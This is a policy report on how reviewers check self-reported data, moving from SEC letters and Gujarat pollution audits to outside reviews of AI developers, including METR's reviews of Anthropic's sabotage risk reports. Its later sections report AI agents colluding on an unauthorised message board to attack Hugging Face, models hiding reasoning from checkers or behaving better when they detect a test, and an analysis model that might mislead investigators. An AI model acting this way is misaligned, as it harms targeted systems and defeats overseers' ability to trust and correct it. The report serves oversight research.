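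The uneven pace of the first round allows one useful comparison. Some developing countries received their findings well before they began to compile their second report, and others will receive them too late to use. If review works, the first group should have fixed more of the faults in its first reports. Countries that submitted early were probably already better organised, so a researcher would have to compare countries that had similar faults in the first round.

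## What reviews of companies' self-reported data show, with and without penalties

AI reports come from companies, which often have more to gain from a false figure than a statistics office does. Regulators in the United States and India have checked companies' reports for decades, and researchers have run at least one randomised trial of such checks, which nobody has done for climate reviews. All of these regulators could seek penalties, so none of the studies shows what reviewers' questions achieve without the threat of penalties. The most useful studies show what happened when other factors, such as publicity or the chance of detection, changed while the penalties stayed the same.

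### Questions from a financial regulator

Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) review the annual reports, quarterly reports and new share offering documents of companies that sell shares to the public. Staff who find a possible deficiency send the company a comment letter asking for clarification or more information (Johnston and Petacchi, 2017, *Regulatory Oversight of Financial Reporting*). The company replies or amends the filing, sometimes after several rounds of questions. The exchange ends when the staff write that they have no further comments, or when they refer the company to the SEC's enforcement division.

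Apart from that last option, the procedure is a lot like a Paris review. Johnston and Petacchi found that the letters generally improved the information available about the companies that received them.

The letters may also change what companies do. *SEC comment letters improved disclosures and tax payments, study finds* (Diepenbrock, 2017) describes research co-written by Tom Kubick of the University of Kansas on letters sent since 2004. Companies that received a letter about tax were more likely to disclose more about their taxes afterwards and to pay more cash to the tax authority. The SEC does not collect taxes, but tax inspectors can also read the published letters, so the risk of penalties from the tax authority may partly explain the higher payments.

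The SEC does not choose letter recipients at random, and studies of this kind have to account for that. Suppose a company normally pays 20% of its profit in tax but pays 10% one year because of an unusual deduction. The SEC staff send a letter asking about it, and the next year the company pays 20% again, as it would have done without the letter. A fair test compares recipients with similar companies that also had an unusual year but received no letter.

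A change in SEC policy provides a better comparison. The SEC sent its letters privately for years and began publishing them in the mid-2000s. *The Effect of Enforcement Transparency*, Duro's summary of research with two colleagues, reports that the letters had only a weak effect on companies' reporting before the change but appeared to work after it. Investors also began to react more strongly to earnings that companies announced during a review. This increase was larger at companies with more independent directors or more committed institutional investors. The researchers found no conclusive evidence that the SEC's oversight had become more intensive.

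The enforcement division existed in both periods, so the distant threat of a referral was not enough to make private questions work well. This is bad news for the EU, where the AI Office keeps its comments on Model Reports private. The comparison is imperfect, because Congress had tightened the rules on financial reporting after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, and companies may have been improving anyway. Publication may also expose companies to a different kind of penalty by helping shareholders sue.

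Companies can also respond to questions about one distortion by switching to another. Cunningham, Johnson and colleagues (2016) set out to test this in *The Switch Up*, expecting that managers who received a comment letter would rely less on accounting estimates to make their profits look better, since SEC staff look for this, and turn to other methods. Similarly, an AI developer questioned about allowing too few attempts per task could allow more attempts but choose easier tasks. Reviewers would have to check whether the rest of the test had stayed the same.

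### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on false reporting comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must have an environmental audit every year. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends the results to the state's pollution control board.

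The scheme's written rules included sensible safeguards. An audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

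Duflo and colleagues worked with the board and studied all 473 plants that they found eligible in two industrial regions. They randomly placed about half in a reformed system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
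- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system, and near the end of the trial the engineers repeated measurements at some of them too. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that only 41% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. An auditor who invents a number has good reason to choose one in that range, because a very low reading might attract attention.

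Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. Auditors in both systems had to make recommendations on pollution control, so advice to the plants does not explain the improvement either.

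The trial cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus mattered. But it started for all these auditors at the same time, so something else could have caused the rise. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some parts would work alone. For example, an auditor who was paid more but faced no risk of a repeat measurement could keep the extra money without reporting more accurately.

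The result matters for the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 and for the White House accord, because the government doesn't assign the auditor under either. An AI regulator could at least ask what the developer paid its auditor, since a fee well below the cost of running the tests would be a warning sign, as it was in Gujarat.

### What the trial shows about penalties

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Nearly all the reduction came from water pollution, and it was concentrated in the highest fifth of readings. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

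The trial did not vary the penalties. The board could fine or close plants in either group, and had cut off utilities to about 10% of them in the year before the trial. In the earlier condition for profitable concealment, the reform raised *p*, the chance of detection, but did not change *F*, the fine.

The board's records suggest that the penalties mattered. Closure warnings and disconnections made up less than 10% of the board's actions when its inspectors found pollution above the limit but less than 1.5 times it, and more than 70% when pollution was above ten times the limit. The plants that cleaned up were therefore the ones likely to face the most severe penalties after an honest audit. But the dirtiest plants may also have had the cheapest improvements left to make, so this doesn't prove that the penalties were the cause. Testing that would require repeating the trial where accurate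 audits have no consequences.

The size of the reduction is also less certain than the improvement in honesty. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reason to think the extreme readings were real, because those plants had a record of violations. They followed the plants for only two years and warn that auditors might eventually collude with the engineers who check them.

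The reform did not get more plants to file reports. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit, although the law allowed the board to close them for it. Duflo and colleagues found signs that the plants that did not file under the old system included especially dirty ones. For such a plant, filing nothing may have been safer than filing a bad report. A regime that penalizes bad results therefore needs an equally credible penalty for not reporting.

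### Toxic releases and air monitors

Many US industrial plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA also has its own air monitors. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the plants' reports with the monitor readings and found that when plants reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always show similar drops.

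The plants do not supply the monitor readings, so this check is independent, like atmospheric measurements of national emissions. It has a similar weakness, since the readings also depend on wind and other nearby sources and cannot show which plant's figure is wrong.

De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at first digits. In many large sets of natural measurements, low first digits are more common than high ones. Under Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is

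log₁₀(1 + 1/d),

or about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. People who make up numbers tend to spread the digits more evenly. If the monitored concentrations of a chemical follow the falling pattern, the reported releases should follow it too. A departure from the pattern may also come from honest rounding or rough estimates, so it cannot prove fraud.

The EPA combines checks like these with questions to individual facilities. It says that in its data-quality calls, staff contact the facilities that report the largest releases or the largest changes since the previous year. According to the EPA's *TRI Data Quality*, staff also look for facilities that have large amounts of an easily evaporating chemical on site but report small releases to air, that report the same quantities for more than two years, or that give different figures to another EPA programme.

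The last test would suit AI, since the same developers now answer to several governments. For example, the EU's AI Office could compare OpenAI's incident reports with what the company told California's Attorney General. The two regulators would need permission to share this information, or one would have to publish what it received.

### Greenhouse-gas reports from US facilities

The EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program is the closest company-level equivalent of a national inventory. About 8,200 large emitters must report each year, according to Chemnick (2026) in *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*. Automatic tests flag suspicious entries, EPA staff ask the facility about them, and the facility either explains the figure or submits a corrected report.

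This corrects mistakes such as a wrong unit cheaply and without a site visit. But a facility's figures, like a country's inventory, can pass every consistency check and still be too low.

The programme's recent history also shows how a reporting duty can stop working while it remains law. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting for most industries and to suspend it until the 2034 reporting year for most parts of the oil and gas industry (EPA, 2025). The agency then moved the deadline for 2025 data from March to October 2026 (EPA, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*, 2026). That October it postponed the deadline again, to 10 March 2027 (EPA reporting website, 2026).

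The agency said it delayed reporting a second time because it needed to consider more than 50,000 comments and its reporting software was not ready, according to the National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026). It has also lost nearly a quarter of its staff since January 2025. Two environmental groups sued over the delay on 22 October. Data for 2026 are due on 31 March 2027, three weeks after the data for 2025.

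The programme has still been harder to end than the federal AI reporting scheme, because it rests on a final rule. By early November 2026, more than a year after proposing the repeal, the EPA had not finished it. Some businesses had asked the agency to keep all or part of the programme, and senators from both parties had urged it to withdraw the proposal. But the agency has meanwhile gone without a year of data, because nobody has had to submit the reports that reviewers would question. Colorado, which had relied on the EPA's software for its own programme, made its own forms instead of waiting.

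### From thousands of firms to a few AI developers

| Gain | What accompanied it | Would questions alone achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller disclosure | Published SEC letters, with possible referral to enforcement | Partly; even with that threat, private letters had a weak effect |
| Correction of slips and inconsistencies | EPA queries about required reports | Probably, if the company has nothing to lose by correcting them |
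| Truthful results when the truth is costly | Independent auditors and repeat measurements | Unlikely |
| Less pollution | More accurate audits and existing penalties | No good evidence that they would |

The second row is partly a judgement, because the EPA's queries were also backed by law. The case for relying on questions alone would be stronger if companies answered more frankly when nobody could punish them, but none of these studies tests whether they do.

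Some of the methods need data from many companies. The EPA can compare one power station with hundreds of others, but a regulator overseeing ten AI developers can hardly tell what an unusual report looks like. Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit comes first, is no use with so few figures either. Among 20 figures, about six should begin with 1, but three or nine would not be surprising.

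Repeat measurement should transfer better, because a factory's pollution changes from day to day while a saved version of a model stays the same. There are also few enough developers that a regulator could check more than a sample. If a regulator repeated a random 20% of tests, a developer that falsified three results would have a 49% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8³). A developer that falsified only one would have a 20% chance, below the 40% detection rate that honesty required in the earlier invented example. The regulator should therefore repeat every test that could delay a release, and sample the rest.

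Assigning auditors is harder when there are few developers and few qualified testing companies, and when those companies need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor has to get to know a client. They also say that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputation, but add that recent US experience suggests this is not enough to keep reports reliable.

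Repeating the tests in a developer's report will not reveal any tests the developer left out. The Gujarat auditors had a fixed list of pollutants to measure, and an AI regulator would need a similar list of tests before paying to have any repeated.

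## Outside reviews of AI companies' own disclosures

So far, most outside reviewers of AI companies' reports have been academics and nonprofit researchers with no legal powers. They can ask questions and publish what they find, but they cannot fine anyone. Their work is the closest thing in AI to a facilitative review, except that companies have no duty to answer them.

### Three editions of a transparency index

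The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100, with one point for each item that a company adequately discloses. The items range from the compute used to train its main model to its protection for whistleblowers. A team from Stanford and other universities publishes the index, and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gives its aim as encouraging companies to share more. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe all three editions:

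| Edition | Source of the information | Companies scored | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The team's own search of public sources | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | Reports from the companies | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | Reports from seven companies; the team's own search for six | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Companies could dispute their scores from the start. In 2024 the team also asked them to submit reports, then spent several months discussing their practices with employees. This resembles the question stage of a climate review. On average, companies published new information on 16.6 of the 100 items, and every company from the first edition published something new. Several gave figures for training compute and hardware for the first time. Several also earned new points more easily, simply by stating that they did not use human labour to create training data.

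The 100 items were the same in both years, so easier criteria cannot explain the rise in the average score from 37 to 58. Selection may explain some of it, because a company that expected a poor score could stay out in 2024. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that the team contacted 19 developers and 14 sent reports, whereas in 2023 the team scored companies whether or not they cooperated. The average of 16.6 new disclosures per company is better evidence that asking companies for information led them to disclose more, but they also knew that the team would publish a ranking. The 2024 paper claims only that the index drives improvement "in tandem with other interventions".

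The index also measures disclosure rather than accuracy, so a company that reported half its true training compute would get the same point as one that reported the correct figure.

### Whether the 2024 gains lasted

The average fell by 17 points in 2025, but much of the fall comes from changes to the index. The team replaced the list of items and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), set a higher standard for several of them. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. These four averaged about 22, judging by the group averages that Wan and colleagues report. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. Five companies from the 2024 edition had also dropped out.

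Some companies did become less open. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while Google's, Anthropic's and Amazon's fell by six or fewer. The stricter criteria applied to all of them, so they can't easily explain such different losses. Mistral and Anthropic had both sent reports in 2024, but in 2025 the team had to gather their information on its own.

AI21 Labs is the clearest example of lost progress. It disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and still ranked among the top three companies. Each new model needs new figures, so a company can withdraw a disclosure by not repeating it.

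These cases show that companies can drop voluntary disclosures with few consequences, but they are not evidence that a legal duty would have preserved the disclosures, because the index has no comparison group of companies under such a duty. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice scored slightly higher than other companies, but they had chosen to sign, and most of their advantage came from subjects such as usage policies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the scores mainly to how much each company cares about transparency, and finds little sign of pressure on the industry as a whole.

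The team could have measured the fall better by scoring the nine returning companies on both the old and new lists. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest, so the new list has only one year of results so far.

### METR's questions to Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe in certain ways. The company wrote the first one as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy, according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

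The procedure is much like a review under the Paris Agreement. METR reads a draft, sends questions, shares its findings with the company and publishes them after the company has responded. For the pilot, METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions in writing, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous capability.

METR rates each issue by its effect on the report's main conclusion. A "minor" issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion, a "significant" one adds real uncertainty, and a "critical" one would probably change it. These ratings show readers which faults matter most, which the recommendations and encouragements in climate reviews do not. METR also states whether it agrees with the conclusion, while climate reviewers are not allowed to make that kind of judgement about a country's target.

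The first three reviews are METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from start to publication | 10 weeks | 4 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Unpublished evidence | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, one formal interview | Unredacted report, draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Supplement on the evidence, answers from the March review |
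| METR's view | Agreed that the risk was low | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak | Agreed, but found the report's own evidence inadequate |
| Effect of revisions on METR's list of issues | Significant issues fell from six to three, minor ones from 17 to nine | Two significant and six minor issues removed | One significant and one minor issue removed |

The best example of a useful question comes from the pilot. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its reasons from the people who check them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its report, even though the new answer weakened its case and nobody could have fined it for keeping the old one.

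Another correction took two reviews. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none thought it could. In March, METR pointed out that five had first answered differently and changed their answers only after the company contacted them. During the next review, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly given the new answer. METR expected the company to correct this in its report. A new team might not have returned to the survey, which is an argument against the rule in climate reporting that the same team may not review a country twice in a row.

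The correction did not make the survey much more useful. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so even 16 sincere answers would not show that the risk was very low. METR removed two issues from its May review because it expected Anthropic to change the wording of its report, but the main weakness in the evidence remained.

### Issues that returned

METR's reviews are recent, but readers can already track some findings from one review to the next. In October 2025, METR wrote that Anthropic might be underestimating how often a model can tell it is being tested. METR listed this as a significant issue because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. In March 2026, the same problem was METR's main disagreement with Anthropic, and Anthropic's revisions did not resolve it.

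The pilot report's conclusion depended on the assumption that no other major AI developer was using Anthropic's models on a large scale. METR also noticed that the later report omitted this assumption and wanted it restored, much as a climate review team might ask why a country had stopped reporting an emissions source.

Anthropic sent its revised report in March, less than three weeks after receiving the first questions. That was enough time to correct the wording, but probably not to design and run new experiments. A better test would be whether the next few reports include the experiments METR recommended.

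Opus 4.6 was already on the market when the March review began, so METR's questions could not delay its release. METR's confidence depended partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Reviewers who examine a model before its release won't have evidence from public use, so they will need better test results from the company.

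### Who decided what the public could read

Anthropic checked each review before publication because METR had signed a confidentiality agreement. It could also veto the March and May 2026 reviews. It used neither power to change METR's conclusions, although METR made one minor point vaguer to protect information about how Anthropic had trained the model. The veto may still have affected the reviews, since reviewers may soften a criticism before the company sees it, without outsiders knowing.

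METR used two methods that a regulator could copy. It read the passages Anthropic had removed from the public reports and judged whether the company had good reason to remove them. In 2026 it also published each review in two versions, one from before the company's revisions and one from after. METR (2026) recommends the first version to readers. Anyone can compare the two versions to see what the review changed, which is impossible with the EU's comments on Model Reports because they are private.

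METR marked several issues in the March review as resolved based on correspondence with Anthropic, but the public did not always learn what the company had said. As with the EU's missing emissions estimates, the reviewers were satisfied but readers still lacked the information.

Anthropic changed these terms in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received office space, company computers and access to internal systems, and that they may publish without prior approval. Anthropic can still remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may publicly describe what Anthropic removed and say whether METR agrees.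 It also reports that evaluators with the lowest level of access still need permission to publish.

Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report show how much reviewers' access can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. They saw only the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. METR's reviewers also had extensive unpublished data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

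Climate reviewers may not make this kind of finding about the conditions a country attaches to its target, and a company might have been tempted to veto it under the older terms. But METR might have reached the same view with less access, so one example can't show what the extra data contributed.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. People had previously believed that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's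 *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The investigators originally planned a two-day visit and received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They questioned how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts and noted that the set was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators then substantially revised their report.

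They also tested whether the new set was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity, although parts of many transcripts were missing. This is a good way to look for omissions, but OpenAI supplied both sets of data.

The investigation was only a partial check on OpenAI's account. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The investigators could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their task. OpenAI drew on their findings for its report, so agreement between the two accounts is weaker evidence than if they were fully independent.

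The investigators stated other limits too:

- They could not run the main model involved in the attack or search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- They had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents made mistakes, some of which took a long time to notice.
- The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

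OpenAI could redact any unpublished information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stood by its conclusions, but admitted that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had influenced some decisions about wording and redactions. Few reviewers are this open about depending on a company's goodwill, and others probably feel the same pressure.

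METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Willing companies and missing standards

The METR reviews mostly show how Anthropic responds to questions it has invited. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also covers Google, Meta and OpenAI, but all four companies agreed to take part. A company with a serious problem to hide can refuse. The transparency index is less vulnerable to this because it can score an unwilling company, but only on what that company has already made public.

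Companies can also limit a review by choosing its subject. The May 2026 review covered automated research but not the same report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for an outside review of a risk report but had not done so for the August report (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

METR's interviews for the pilot show how hard it is to find a deliberate omission under these conditions. METR wanted to ask employees the same questions Anthropic had answered in writing, before the employees saw those answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. If one in ten of the relevant employees knew an answer was false and would say so, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 10% chance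 of exposing it, and ten interviews would have about a 65% chance.

Reviewers can also depend on companies financially. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund the work of Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it from inside, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that such firms should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The Gujarat trial gives their concern some support.

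These reviews have no agreed standard yet. Climate reviewers compare a report with rules governments adopted, while METR assesses an argument Anthropic designed, partly against thresholds Anthropic chose. Evaluators might disagree about whether an issue is "significant" or minor. The transparency index applies the same criteria to every company but does not check whether the answers are true. The OECD questionnaire has a common format but no expert review.

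METR's list of assumptions could be a starting point for a standard questionnaire. METR had already used a similar list with OpenAI for GPT-5, so at least two companies have answered much the same questions. Anthropic's answers are still unpublished. A regulator could send one list to every developer, including those that would never invite a reviewer, and decide in advance which answers to make public.
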